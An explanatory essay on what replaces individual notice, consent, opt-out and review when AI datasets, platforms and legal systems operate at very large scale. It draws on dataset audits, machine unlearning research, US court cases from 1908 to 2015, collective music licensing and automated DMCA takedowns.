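# What replaces individual notice, consent, opt-out and review when AI works at a scale that defeats them

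## Individual duties and what large numbers do to them

Laws, professional codes and custom often require one party to deal with people one at a time. A surgeon asks each patient before operating, and an office that rejects an application has to look at that application. An individual duty is an obligation owed to each affected person or for each item, and it works reasonably well when the party that owes it has a manageable number of cases. Operators of web crawlers, large online platforms and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models have billions. They often say that performing the duty case by case is infeasible, and a substitute then takes its place, such as a notice on a website, a regulator's audit or a fund that pays claimants. Courts and legislatures accepted substitutes long before the web, and AI has greatly increased the number of people these affect. When a substitute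 replaces an individual duty, does anyone still have to answer to the people concerned, or has the duty shrunk?

### Notice, consent, opt-out and review

Notice is the duty to inform someone. Suppose a letting agent obtains a tenant's credit history from a credit-reference agency. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires the agent to inform the tenant within a month at the latest. The law calls the tenant the "data subject", meaning the person the data is about. The agent must tell her who holds the data and why, where it came from, and that she has the right to object and to complain to a regulator. Most of her other rights are useless without this knowledge.

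Consent is the duty to ask people before acting and to accept a refusal, as when a surgeon asks a patient to sign a form. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) recall the ancient advice to physicians to conceal most things from the patient, and they describe how the Nuremberg Code, a response to the medical atrocities of the Second World War, pushed medicine towards asking. Valid consent came to require a patient who is capable of deciding, has adequate information and chooses freely. The GDPR applies much the same idea to data and adds a right, at least on paper, to withdraw consent at any time.

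An opt-out is a weaker veto because silence counts as agreement. A shop may send its newsletter until the customer unsubscribes. This protects only people who know that something is going on and take the trouble to object. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the removal tools that accompany public image datasets on these grounds, since a person must learn that her picture is in the dataset and then find it before she can ask for anything.

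Review is the duty to look at the particular case. If a benefits office refuses a claim, the claimant can ask an official to go through the file again. She gets a decision on her own facts, usually with reasons, and some chance that a human will notice any mistake.

### From web page to model

The non-profit organisation Common Crawl runs a crawler, a program that automatically fetches web pages and follows their links, and publishes the results as an archive. Hong and colleagues traced how images pass from that archive into DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images. Its curators took image addresses from archives dated 2014 to 2022, along with each image's "alt text", the description that screen readers read aloud to blind visitors. They removed whatever automatic filters flagged as unfit and published a table of the remaining addresses and captions. Anyone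 who wants the images runs a script that downloads them from the original sites. One woman's photograph may then be on the site where she posted it, in the archive, and on the computers of everyone who ran the script. Users had downloaded DataComp's datasets about 2.2 million times when the study appeared.

Deleting a photograph at the source does little about the other copies. Hong and colleagues found a picture of a military document bearing a social security number. An account in the owner's name had posted it on social media, but the crawl had taken it from a copy on an image-hosting site. When the team ran the download script in April 2025, about a fifth of the links failed, many because the image was gone or the site now refused access. The captions were still in the table, and earlier downloaders were not obliged to discard their copies.

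An AI model consists of numbers, called parameters or weights, often billions of them. In training, the developer feeds in examples batch by batch, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the model's predictions slightly better. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) explains that ordinary training mixes all sources into one shared set of weights, any of which may owe its value to several sources at once. The weights therefore contain no separate entry for a person that a clerk could find and delete, as in a file. They still hold traces of the training data, since researchers have got models to reproduce training images and personal details almost exactly.

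*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes the thorough way for a developer to handle a deletion request, which is to remove the item from the training data and train a new model from scratch. This is often prohibitively expensive for the largest models, and because requests keep arriving, even a company that handled them in batches might have to retrain many times. Retraining ensures that the item had no effect on the new weights, but the new model may still produce something like it. For example, a model whose developer had removed every copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw something that resembles him.

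Cheaper methods adjust the finished model or filter its output. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removing information from suppressing it, and later work supports the distinction. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues mathematically that a language model's final stage, which turns internal activity into words, can reveal almost nothing about a fact that earlier layers still encode. Ghosal and colleagues cite an experiment in which merely storing the weights at lower numerical precision brought back supposedly erased information. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that stronger suppression does not necessarily mean better removal. A person who withdraws her consent after training may therefore get a filter, which is useful but is not what she asked for. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that she cannot withdraw consent as quickly as she can give it.

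### Ten seconds an image

Having people check the material in a large dataset before training could take thousands of person-years. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes a public dataset of 5.85 billion images. At ten seconds an image, checking them all would take 58.5 billion seconds, or 16.25 million hours. A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 hours a year, so the job would take 8,125 person-years, or about 200 people working for forty years each. *Models All The Way Down* (Buschek and Thorp, 2024) gives a figure of 781 years, based on one second an image and a slightly longer working year, which is consistent with this estimate.

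At fifteen dollars an hour, the wages come to about 244 million dollars, or four cents an image. A small non-profit organisation could not pay that, but a company that spends billions on computing could, even if it might prefer not to.

The figure is also based on a person looking at every image, and few people would organise the work that way. The easiest way to reduce the work is to remove duplicates. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) repeats an estimate that the same dataset contains 700 million of them. Filtering saves far more work. If software flags one image in a hundred (an assumption, for illustration) and people look only at those, the work falls by 99 per cent.

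| What people look at | Images | Work at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5.85 billion | 8,125 person-years |
| Everything except 700 million duplicates | 5.15 billion | about 7,150 person-years |
| The 1% that a filter flags | 58.5 million | about 81 person-years |
| A random sample | 100,000 | about seven weeks for one person |

Reviewing the sample in the last row takes far less work than reviewing the full dataset, but it shows only roughly how many images have a problem, not which ones across the dataset. If 1,000 of the 100,000 sampled images show an identity document, the curator can estimate that the whole dataset holds about 58.5 million such images, give or take 3.6 million. Any given picture had a one in 58,500 chance of being in the sample, so sampling can't count as a review for the person in it. Even if the sample contains no such images, the full set could still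 hold some 175,000 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

Hong and colleagues combined sampling with software to test CommonPool's privacy safeguard. By default, the download script blurs every face that a detection program has marked. They ran a second, commercial detector over 100,000 random images, and it found faces in 1,445 where the original program had found none. People then checked those 1,445 images, which would take about four hours at ten seconds each, and confirmed real faces in 854. Scaled up to the full dataset, this gives between 100 and 119 million images with unblurred faces. The true number is probably higher, because people never checked the images in which both programs missed a face. The audit needed little human labor, but it did not notify any of the people in the images.

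### What "infeasible" can mean

Someone who calls an individual duty infeasible may be making any of three claims, and they call for different replies.

Notice may be impossible because nobody can find the person. A scraped street photograph shows a face but no name or address. More money would not help much and might do harm, because the curator would have to identify everyone in a collection of faces before notifying them, which is a worse intrusion than not notifying them.

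More often the organisation could perform the duty, but at a cost out of proportion to what is at stake. A large total cost doesn't show this by itself, because the number of people who bear the risk grows with it. Web-scraped datasets contain both pictures of garden chairs and scans of people's passports, and four cents per image is a lot to spend on the first but very little on the second. An organisation can fairly reply that one more message may do its recipient little good, particularly if she already gets too many to read, but it needs some evidence about the recipients beyond how many there are.

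The remaining claim is that compliance would defeat the project. This is true of a bank that reports a customer for suspected money laundering, because telling him would ruin the report. Developers have a weaker case when they make this claim about training data. A dataset made only of images whose owners agreed would be smaller and possibly worse, but it would exist. That loss should be counted among the burdens of compliance when they are weighed against the stakes.

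European law recognises all three claims. Article 14 of the GDPR excuses individual notice where it is impossible, would take disproportionate effort, or would seriously impair the aims of the processing. An organisation that relies on any of these exceptions must still protect the people concerned, including by making the information public. The current British text, in the chapter *Rights of the data subject*, gives the exception for serious impairment its own clause and lists the number of data subjects as one factor in judging disproportionate effort.

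The number of cases does not by itself settle what happens to individual duties, because the automation that multiplies the cases also makes each one less work to handle. In the crawl that Schuhmann and colleagues describe, one small rented computer processed 10,000 image links in ten to fifteen minutes. A person spending ten seconds on each image would need 28 hours. A program that fast can also record where each item came from, look for an instruction not to copy it, and send an email where the page gives an address, if someone decides that it should. Hong and colleagues found that the CommonPool script obeys a refusal attached to a single image but ignores robots.txt, the file in which a site tells crawlers which of its pages to leave alone. One of the script's developers gave practicality as the reason. A site owner who wants to refuse must therefore tag every image separately, which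 shifts the work from the party that owes the duty to the party that benefits from it.

A model's internal design can also make it easier to withdraw a source. Ghosal and colleagues trained a language model with one billion parameters on Wikipedia, treating each of about 6 million articles as a source that somebody might later withdraw. In certain layers, 500 of the model's "neurons" (small computing units) were active for every article. A random-number generator also assigned each article its own set of 100 neurons from a pool of another 8,000. The model stored facts peculiar to one article mostly in that article's set, where other texts interfered less, and knowledge common to many articles in the shared neurons. Switching off an article's set largely removed the knowledge that only that article had supplied, while related knowledge survived. The result closely matched a model retrained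 without the article.

This model was small, and its developers had to decide before training what would count as a source. The method also works better for a publisher than for a private person, because a fact about the person that appears in several articles counts as common knowledge and remains when any one of them is removed. Still, the method shows that deletion is difficult partly because of how developers have chosen to build models.

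### Who answers, and to whom

To judge a substitute, it helps to know what the individual duty did for accountability. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability narrowly. It exists where an actor must explain and defend its conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgment, and where the actor "may face consequences". The forum might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The consequences can be as informal as bad publicity, but they have to be possible, and for Bovens this possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information. Transparency alone is not enough, because publishing a document does not ensure that any particular forum will examine it.

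An individual duty creates this relationship on a small scale. The tenant who never heard from the letting agent can demand to know why and complain to a regulator, which can fine the agent. The answers to four questions show how much of the relationship is left when a web page replaces the message.

The first question is who now owes the duty. Bovens's actor is hard to identify when crawler, curator and developer can each point to the next. Hong and colleagues report that when someone found their own medical records in an image dataset, one of its makers answered that the hosting website was responsible. The second question is whether outsiders can check that the duty is met, because a forum that has only the actor's word has little to judge. The third is whether an affected person can still be heard. Bovens does not demand this, since an auditor can be a good forum without ever meeting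 the people concerned, but an individual duty gave each of them a voice, and that is the first thing large numbers threaten. The fourth is what follows a breach, because without consequences the actor can choose whether to comply.

These questions do not cover consent. Bovens treats accountability as retrospective, an account the actor gives after the fact, and he classes participation in advance as something else. Consent comes in advance, so a substitute might do well on all four questions and still take away a person's chance to say no.

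The substitutes fall into five groups. Public notice uses a website or newspaper to publish information that would otherwise be sent to each person. *Informing data subjects*, guidance from the French data protection authority, CNIL, accepts this for AI training data where individual messages would be impossible or disproportionate. Signals and defaults replace individual requests for permission with a machine-readable mark or a rule about what silence means. Systemic duties with audit require an operator to assess and manage the risks of its whole system, while a regulator or independent auditor examines that work instead of single decisions. Under collective representation, an organisation gives or refuses permission on behalf of many people, and may grant one licence covering all their works. Pooled payment puts money into a fund, from which people who can show that they qualify receive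 a share.

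## How courts and legislatures dealt with large numbers before the web, 1908 to 1980

More than a century ago, American judges began ruling on how many people are too many to hear. The cases applied the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids a state to take anyone's property without "due process of law" (roughly, a fair procedure). Two early cases, decided seven years apart, concerned property taxes in Denver.

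### A hearing for a few owners but not for a city

In the first case the city had paved a street and billed the owners of the lots along it. A board of public works divided the cost among the lots. The city clerk published each lot's share in a newspaper, invited written objections within thirty days, and promised that the city council would hear them. Wolfe Londoner and other owners sent in a long list of objections, including that some lots had gained less from the paving than their owners were being charged. The council met without telling the owners, declared that nobody had objected to the board's division of the cost, and approved the bills.

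In *Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court struck down a tax on property owners for paving a street. It held that an owner must have a chance to be heard before the tax becomes final. Letting him send in a letter was not enough. He must be able to support his complaint "by argument however brief, and, if need be, by proof, however informal". The city could still announce the hearing in a newspaper, and it did not have to hold one on whether to pave the street.

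In the second case, state tax authorities raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 per cent. A landowning company objected that it had had no hearing, and lost in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had dissented in Londoner's case, wrote that when a rule affects many people, it is not practical to give each of them "a direct voice in its adoption". Their protection was "their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule", which in practice means voting. Holmes pointed out that the state could have doubled the tax rate without hearing from anyone.

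An order like this can still hurt a particular owner. Suppose two houses are worth $10,000 each, and the assessor has valued one at $7,000 and the other at $10,000. A 40 per cent increase raises the first to $9,800, close to its true value, and the second to $14,000. Holmes admitted that such injustice was possible, but answered that the second owner had already had the usual opportunity to appeal against his own valuation.

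Holmes distinguished the paving case on two grounds: it concerned only a small number of people, and the city had charged each of them "upon individual grounds". The two usually go together, but a platform that removes ten million posts, judging each by its content, makes individual decisions about a great many people. Under Holmes's reasoning, the platform would not have to consult every user about its general rules. That reasoning gives much less support for refusing to look at a particular post, since he relied on owners having a separate chance to contest their own valuations. Users also lack the political remedy, because they do not elect the people who write a company's rules.

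### Newspaper notices and letters

The next question was how hard an institution must try to tell people that their rights are at stake. In the 1940s a New York bank, Central Hanover, pooled the money of 113 small trusts into one fund of nearly three million dollars. State law required the bank to submit its accounts to a court periodically, and once the court approved them, no beneficiary could sue over how the bank had managed the money in that period. The bank notified beneficiaries of the court proceeding by advertising in a local newspaper once a week for four weeks. The advertisement named the trusts but not the beneficiaries. Kenneth Mullane, the court-appointed lawyer for those entitled to the income, objected to this form of notice.

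In *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court divided the beneficiaries of a pooled trust fund according to what the bank knew about them. For those the bank could not trace with reasonable diligence, a newspaper notice was enough, even though they would probably never see it, because no other method was much more likely to reach them. The bank also did not have to search for people with remote or uncertain interests, since constant searches would use up the savings that made the fund worthwhile. But it had the names and addresses of the people to whom it regularly sent income, so it had to notify them, at least by ordinary mail.

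Justice Robert Jackson's test was whether a person "desirous of actually informing the absentee might reasonably adopt" the method. He asked how a careful, thrifty businessman would get information to people already in his files. The bank had mailed a notice to known beneficiaries when it opened the fund, which made it hard to argue that letters were too great a burden.

Jackson accepted that some letters would go astray. The beneficiaries all had the same interest in honest management, so any successful objection would help everyone, and it was enough for the letters to reach most of those who might object. This argument is weaker where people's interests differ. If a woman gets her own photograph removed from a training dataset, for example, that doesn't help the other people in it.

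### Two and a quarter million letters

In a class action, one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the judgment can bind them all. Morton Eisen traded shares in lots of fewer than a hundred. He believed that two brokerage firms, which handled 99 per cent of such trades on the New York Stock Exchange, were overcharging for them. He stood to recover only about $70, too little for any competent lawyer to take the case for him alone, so in 1966 he sued on behalf of all the small traders, about six million people.

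The parties could find the names and addresses of about two million traders by matching the brokers' computer records, and another 250,000 were on lists kept by investment plans. Letters to these 2,250,000 people would cost ten cents each, or $225,000. The trial judge thought this was too much and approved a $21,720 plan to send letters to stock exchange firms and large banks, about 2,000 frequent traders, and 5,000 other class members picked at random. This gave an ordinary identifiable trader about one chance in 450 of getting a letter. Everyone else would have to rely on newspaper advertisements.

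In *Eisen v. Carlisle & Jacquelin* (1974) the Supreme Court rejected the plan. Rule 23, the federal rule on class actions, required individual notice to every member whom the parties could identify "through reasonable effort", and Justice Lewis Powell wrote that nothing in it let a court tailor that duty "to fit the pocketbooks of particular plaintiffs". The letter was meant to tell each trader that the judgment would bind him unless he asked to leave. Eisen argued that nobody with so little at stake would bother to leave, and that good representation made notice unnecessary. Powell replied that this argument would make all notice unnecessary, even in a newspaper. He based the decision on the text of the rule and did not decide whether the Constitution also required letters.

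Each notice cost only ten cents, for a claim that might be worth $70, but the total was prohibitive because Eisen had to pay all of it. The Court also refused to let the trial judge charge 90 per cent of the cost to the brokers. Eisen would not pay, so the Court ordered the dismissal of the class action as he had defined it, leaving him free to propose a smaller class. After eight years there had still been no trial. The New York State Trial Lawyers Association had warned the Court in a brief that a plaintiff's lack of money would deny the other members any realistic access to justice. A duty to notify people individually can defeat the people it protects if the wrong party has to pay for it. In Mullane's case, by contrast, the bank that managed the money also had to write the letters.

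Justice William Douglas, dissenting in part, suggested a cheaper way to give notice. A court could start with a smaller group of investors, such as the 100,000 in a monthly plan with whom one of the brokers already corresponded, or the 150,000 with whom another firm did. The notice could go out with their regular statements, adding only the cost of an extra sheet of paper.

Technology later made it cheaper to notify class members, but the duty to notify everyone identifiable through reasonable effort remained. Many courts had read the Eisen decision as requiring first-class post in every case, but a 2018 amendment in the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2019) made clear that notice may be electronic. The drafting committee warned that some people have little or no access to email and told courts to choose the method most likely to work for the particular class.

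### Representation instead of consent

Class members never agree to the lawsuit in advance. American law puts three safeguards in place of their agreement, and the first is adequate representation. In *Hansberry v. Lee* (1940), landowners had agreed to bar Black people from buying or using their lots. The Illinois courts held that an earlier lawsuit had settled the agreement's validity, even for people who had taken no part in that suit. The Supreme Court reversed because people who want to enforce such an agreement cannot represent those who want to be free of it. Rule 23 (U.S. Code, 2021) now requires the judge to find that the representative's claims are typical of the class and that the representative will "fairly and adequately protect" its interests. The class's lawyers owe a similar duty.

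Members of a class seeking mainly money also have a right to leave, and anyone who does not leave remains in the class. According to *Brief History of Rule 23*, the 1966 drafters chose this default with small consumer claims in mind, because nobody would have enough at stake to sue alone and inertia might keep people from signing up. A member who does nothing therefore benefits if the suit succeeds and loses his own claim if it fails. If the class wants a court order rather than money, as in many civil rights cases, the rule guarantees neither individual notice nor a right to leave. The drafters reasoned that an order about, say, segregation in a school affects everyone there whether or not they sued.

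The last safeguard is the judge, who must approve any settlement of a certified class's claims. If the settlement would bind members, the judge must also hold a hearing and find it "fair, reasonable, and adequate". This scrutiny matters because by then the lawyers on both sides want the settlement to go through. Any member may object. Some objectors abused this right by demanding money to withdraw, and since 2018 a court has had to approve any payment for dropping an objection. The committee also told judges to look at how many people claim their money, and suggested holding back some of the lawyers' fees until that number is known. The individual notice required by *Eisen* is still important, because members who never hear of the case can't opt out or object.

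### One licence for four million songs

Since 1897 American law had given the owner of a copyrighted composition the exclusive right to perform it publicly for profit. Every dance hall that played the music needed permission, but no composer could visit them all. In 1914 Victor Herbert and a handful of other composers founded the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP) to grant permission and collect fees for all its members. Broadcasters set up a rival, Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI), in 1939. By the late 1970s ASCAP controlled about three million works and BMI one million. Both mainly sold blanket licences, which let a station play anything in the catalogue as often as it liked for a set period, usually in return for a percentage of its revenue.

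The television network CBS sued, arguing that composers who sold their work together at one price were fixing prices. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979) the Supreme Court held that the blanket licence was not automatically illegal and sent the case back for a closer examination of the licence's effects on competition. The Court said that thousands of separate negotiations were "a virtual impossibility" for most users, and that no single composer could offer what ASCAP sold, immediate access to its whole catalogue. CBS's own need for a blanket licence was less clear. It would have needed 4,000 to 8,000 individual licences a year, or perhaps 16 to 32 each working day, and the trial judge found that it could have bought them directly from composers. Justice Byron White added in a footnote that new technology might weaken the justification for blanket licences.

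The government sued ASCAP for restraint of trade, and the court-enforced settlement, much amended in 1950, let members keep the right to license their songs themselves. ASCAP had to license anyone who applied in writing. If ASCAP and the applicant could not agree on a fee within 60 days, a judge could set one, and ASCAP had to prove that its price was reasonable. A composer who joined largely gave up the power to refuse a particular station and got a share of the money in return. The pool covered only performances too frequent and brief to negotiate individually. Composers and publishers still sold the rights for stage musicals, recordings and sheet music one by one, because they had time to negotiate them.

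Justice John Paul Stevens, the only dissenter, thought the societies had not shown that smaller licences were unworkable. NBC had once asked for a licence covering 2,217 particular songs, and ASCAP had refused. ASCAP already based its payments to composers on which songs stations played and how often, so it had much of the information it needed to charge by use. Stevens also thought the system favoured established composers, because a newcomer could not win airtime by offering a song cheaply.

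A blanket licence covers only members' works. Sweden and its Nordic neighbours closed this gap around 1960 with copyright laws that introduced extended collective licensing, first for broadcasting. When an organisation representing many authors in a field makes an agreement with a broadcaster, the law extends the terms to authors of the same kind of work who never joined. The broadcaster can then use a poem by someone it has never heard of without risking a lawsuit.

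The outsider gets the same terms as members and can typically claim payment for use of her work, even if the organisation spends its income on common purposes. Under the broadcasting rules she may also forbid the use. This gives her more than a public notice would, because she is owed money whether or not she withdraws. In practice she still has to find out that someone has used her poem, which is hardest for foreign authors and those with no contact with the organisation. For some later uses, such as retransmission of television by cable, the Nordic laws gave her a right to payment but no veto.

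### Research without consent

Medical research starts from a stricter rule, which usually excludes anyone who cannot be asked for consent. Applied to records, this rule would prevent much useful work. A researcher studying whether a drug taken twenty years ago caused heart disease may need the files of 40,000 patients, many of whom have moved or died. Those who could be found and who agreed might also differ from the rest in ways that distort the answer.

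US federal regulations adopted in 1981, following the principles of the Belmont Report of 1979, allow a review board to waive consent. The board must find that the study involves no more than minimal risk, that the waiver will not harm the rights or welfare of the people studied, and that the researcher could not practicably carry out the study without it. The researcher must also give the people studied relevant information afterwards, where appropriate. A later revision added the condition that a study using identifiable records must need them to be identifiable.

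Impracticability alone therefore never justifies skipping consent. The waiver does not cover a risky experiment, however many subjects it has, or a trivial one where asking would merely be a nuisance. The board, not the researcher, decides whether a study qualifies. It must have at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It must document its findings, and it can suspend a study that departs from what it approved.

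The board is still often part of the institution that wants the research done, and outside members can be a small minority. The patients do not appear before it, and many never learn that it met. The rules apply mainly to research that the federal government funds or oversees, so a company using its own money to study its customers may fall outside them.

### What the substitutes had in common

| Substitute | Who owes a duty | Who can check | How an affected person is heard | What may follow a breach |
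|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections instead of hearings | Officials who make the rule | Voters and the press | By voting, and by appealing an individual valuation | Officials lose office |
| Newspaper notice to untraceable people | The trustee | The court | Through a court-appointed lawyer | The decree fails against people who should have had a letter |
| Class action | The representative and the class's lawyers | The judge | By objecting or, in money cases, leaving | The judge rejects the deal, or the judgment does not bind |
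| Blanket music licence | The licensing society | The court and antitrust officials | By licensing songs directly | A judge sets the fee, or the government sues |
| Extended collective licence | The organisation and the user | Courts and, in some countries, a ministry | By claiming payment and often by refusing | A claim for payment or for infringement |
| Waiver of research consent | The researcher | The review board | Usually not at all | The board stops the study, or federal funding ends |

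People are heard least in the second and last rows, and in both the law partly compensated by requiring more of others. Mullane represented the untraceable beneficiaries and took their case to the Supreme Court. The patients have no such advocate, but the regulations limit the risk anyone may expose them to.

Each arrangement also kept part of the individual duty where it was still workable. The bank had to write to the people on its books even though it could not reach others, Denver's owners could still appeal their own valuations, and composers continued to negotiate stage rights one at a time.

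In each of these cases, someone other than the party that wanted to be excused made the final decision on whether the duty was infeasible. Central Hanover followed New York's statute exactly and still had to persuade a court. A researcher has to convince a board, and ASCAP had to answer to a judge. DataComp's developer cited practicality as the reason its script skipped robots.txt, and no comparable body had to accept that reason.

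## Copyright takedown becomes automatic, 1998 to 2016

A magazine publisher can be liable for every infringing photograph it prints, so an editor looks at each one. Internet companies argued that nobody could do this for millions of user posts, and in 1998 the US Congress accepted their argument. Section 512 of the U.S. copyright code, enacted in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), replaced the editor's check with an exchange of notices about particular items. People now had to handle each notice individually, but within about fifteen years machines were writing and answering most of them.

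### The exchange of letters

Section 512 offers a service a "safe harbor", which protects it from damages when its users infringe copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office stresses in *Section 512 of Title 17* that the scheme is voluntary. A service may ignore a notice, but it then risks a lawsuit without that protection.

Suppose a photographer finds her picture on a stranger's blog. She writes to the company that hosts the blog, identifying the picture and the page it appears on. She must state that the notice is accurate and that she believes in good faith that neither she, her agent nor the law authorised the use. The host then has to remove the picture "expeditiously" and tell the blogger.

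If the blogger thinks the removal was a mistake, he can send a counter-notice giving his name, address and telephone number and accepting that a federal court may hear a case against him. The host forwards it to the photographer and must restore the picture ten to fourteen business days later, unless she has told the host that she is suing him. The host never has to decide who is right, and the picture stays down for at least two weeks even if the blogger wins.

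The blogger declares under penalty of perjury his good-faith belief that the host removed his material by mistake or misidentification, while the photographer risks perjury only for her claim that she may act for the copyright owner. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing, or that a host removed it by mistake, must pay for the resulting harm.

This procedure assumes that a person has looked at the page. American law allows "fair use", meaning some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism, news reporting or teaching. A sender who doesn't know how the material is being used can hardly believe that the law forbids the use.

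The blogger's protections cover only material that a service stores for its users. A search engine that deletes a link after a notice has no duty under section 512 to tell the site's owner or restore the link. This mattered little in 1998, but search engines later received most of the notices.

### Machines write to machines

In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) surveyed and interviewed 29 online services and six large senders of notices. Most of the services received dozens or hundreds of notices a year, and their staff still read them. Others, often in music, video or search, received tens of thousands or millions. Large copyright owners had hired firms whose software searched the web and generated notices in bulk. The services receiving these bulk notices built software to process them and stopped reading most of them. Google also let trusted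 senders file in bulk, which made it easier to send more. The researchers did not interview any users whose material had been removed, and they promised most companies confidentiality.

Google's web search received at most a few hundred copyright takedown requests a year before 2009, and about 17 million a week by late 2015. In 2025 it received more than five billion, or nearly 10,000 a minute, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. Google removed about 54 per cent of the links and took no action on about 3 per cent. Another 8 per cent repeated earlier requests.

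The remaining 35 per cent, more than 1.7 billion links, pointed to pages that were not in Google's index. Many were new addresses for pirate sites, which the senders' software had found or predicted before Google did. Google blocks such links in advance. Some senders also use notices to push a site down the rankings, because Google demotes sites that receive many valid notices.

Errors in bulk notices can cost a site money even when the statute penalizes no one. Urban and colleagues describe a music site, under the pseudonym SoundLocker, that adopted commercial filtering software to satisfy the record industry's trade association. The site lost a third of its advertising revenue because of the software and stopped using it in 2013. Within weeks the association was sending Google thousands of requests about the site, up to 18,000 a week. The site's chief executive said almost all were badly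 inaccurate and many pointed to dead links. Google closed the site's advertising account while holding $400,000 of its revenue. This is the company's own account, but it shows how notices can affect a business that has never lost a case in court.

### Checking 108 million requests

Urban and colleagues studied how accurate the notices were using Lumen, a public archive to which Google and a few other companies send copies. Lumen received 288,675 notices containing 108.3 million requests between May and October 2013. The researchers and trained law students examined a random sample of 1,826 requests by hand.

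In 4.2 per cent of requests, the targeted material plainly did not match the work that the sender claimed to own. Scaled up, this suggests about 4.5 million mistaken requests in six months, or between about two and seven million allowing for the margin of error. In one example from the archive, a notice meant to protect a song by the singer Usher targeted a film called *House of Usher*. A larger group, 28.4 per cent, had other features that raised questions about their validity. About 15 per cent of requests did not clearly identify the work or the allegedly infringing material, and 7.3 per cent targeted material that might be fair use.

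The 28.4 per cent figure counts requests of doubtful validity, and nobody knows how many of them a court would have rejected. Over two-thirds of all the requests concerned file-sharing or file-search sites, where a badly drafted notice may still point to a pirated film. The sample is also almost entirely requests to Google and leaves out YouTube. Google helped fund the study and had an interest in the result, although the researchers report that no funder influenced the method or saw the findings before publication.

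Other features of the method hide errors. In 26 per cent of cases the coders could not examine the material, usually because it was no longer online, and they assumed the sender was right. If all the mismatches were among the requests they could examine, the mismatch rate for those requests was about 5.7 per cent. Google also withheld duplicate requests and some of the requests it had refused from the data.

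People also send bad notices without the help of software. The team took a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, where most senders were individuals or small businesses working without automated detection. Seventy per cent raised serious questions. One woman had sent more than half of the sample, and none of her complaints concerned copyright. Without her requests, the share was 36.8 per cent. An earlier study by Urban and Laura Quilter had examined 876 notices from 2002 to 2005, before automation, and found serious questions about the copyright claim in 31 per cent. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that automation mainly increased the number of mistakes and reduced the chance that anyone would notice them.

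Urban and colleagues found no counter-notices in their samples, and the services they interviewed called the procedure impractical and little used. The statute's gap for search links may explain part of this. Users with a good case may also hesitate to give a large company their address and risk a lawsuit.

### Must a machine consider fair use?

In 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video on YouTube of her small son dancing in the kitchen while a Prince song played. Universal, which managed the rights to the song, had an employee search YouTube for Prince's music. It instructed him to look for videos in which a song was the focus, but its guidelines did not mention fair use. Universal sent YouTube a notice listing more than 200 videos, including Lenz's, which YouTube took down. YouTube restored the video after she sent a counter-notice, and she sued Universal for misrepresentation.

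In *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp.* (2015), a federal appeals court held that anyone sending a takedown notice must first consider fair use. The court reasoned that because the law authorises fair use, a sender who has not considered it cannot believe in good faith that a video is unauthorised. The court also allowed Lenz to seek nominal damages, although she had lost little money.

The decision gives users limited protection. The court asked what the sender actually believed, so a sender who considers fair use and sincerely reaches an unreasonable conclusion is not liable. A company that claims to have considered fair use can still be liable if there is evidence that it did not, but the wrongly accused user has to find that evidence. Lenz's case settled in 2018, eleven years after the notice.

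Universal had used a human searcher, so the court did not have to decide whether a program can consider fair use. Its 2015 opinion suggested, without ruling on the point, that software might handle the clear cases, such as an upload whose picture and sound both match a single work almost from beginning to end, while people reviewed the rest. The judges deleted this passage when they amended the opinion in 2016. A sender that relies on software can therefore still argue that its programmers considered fair use when they set the rules, and a user can answer that nobody considered it for her video. Urban and colleagues proposed the simpler remedy of making senders swear under penalty of perjury that the infringement claim itself is accurate.

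### Content ID

The duty in Lenz's case applies to notices under section 512, and YouTube now handles almost all copyright claims without such notices. YouTube launched Content ID in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it for a billion dollars. A copyright owner supplies a reference file, such as a recording of a song. The system reduces the file to a "fingerprint" and compares it with the videos that users upload. When it finds a match, it blocks the video, tracks its viewers or gives the owner its advertising revenue, depending on what the owner has chosen.

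Any copyright owner can request a removal through YouTube's web form, but Content ID is open only to those who can show that they need it and have the resources to manage it. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, YouTube had approved 7,626 owners for Content ID, of whom 4,454 used it that year. Those 4,454 accounted for 99.48 per cent of copyright actions on the site, while 295,531 others used the web form. Owners chose to earn money from over 90 per cent of their Content ID claims, and YouTube had paid them more than $12 billion by the end of 2024.

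This resembles the blanket music licence in that it pays owners for uses too numerous to negotiate. It can also help users. YouTube can leave up wedding videos with popular songs in them while the songs' owners collect the advertising money, but a video service without such a system told Urban and colleagues that it would probably have to remove them. *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* (2017) says automated enforcement may make platforms more welcoming to some kinds of content, but warns that it may unduly burden fair use. Fingerprint matching can detect a film clip in a review, but it can't determine whether the reviewer needed the clip to make a point.

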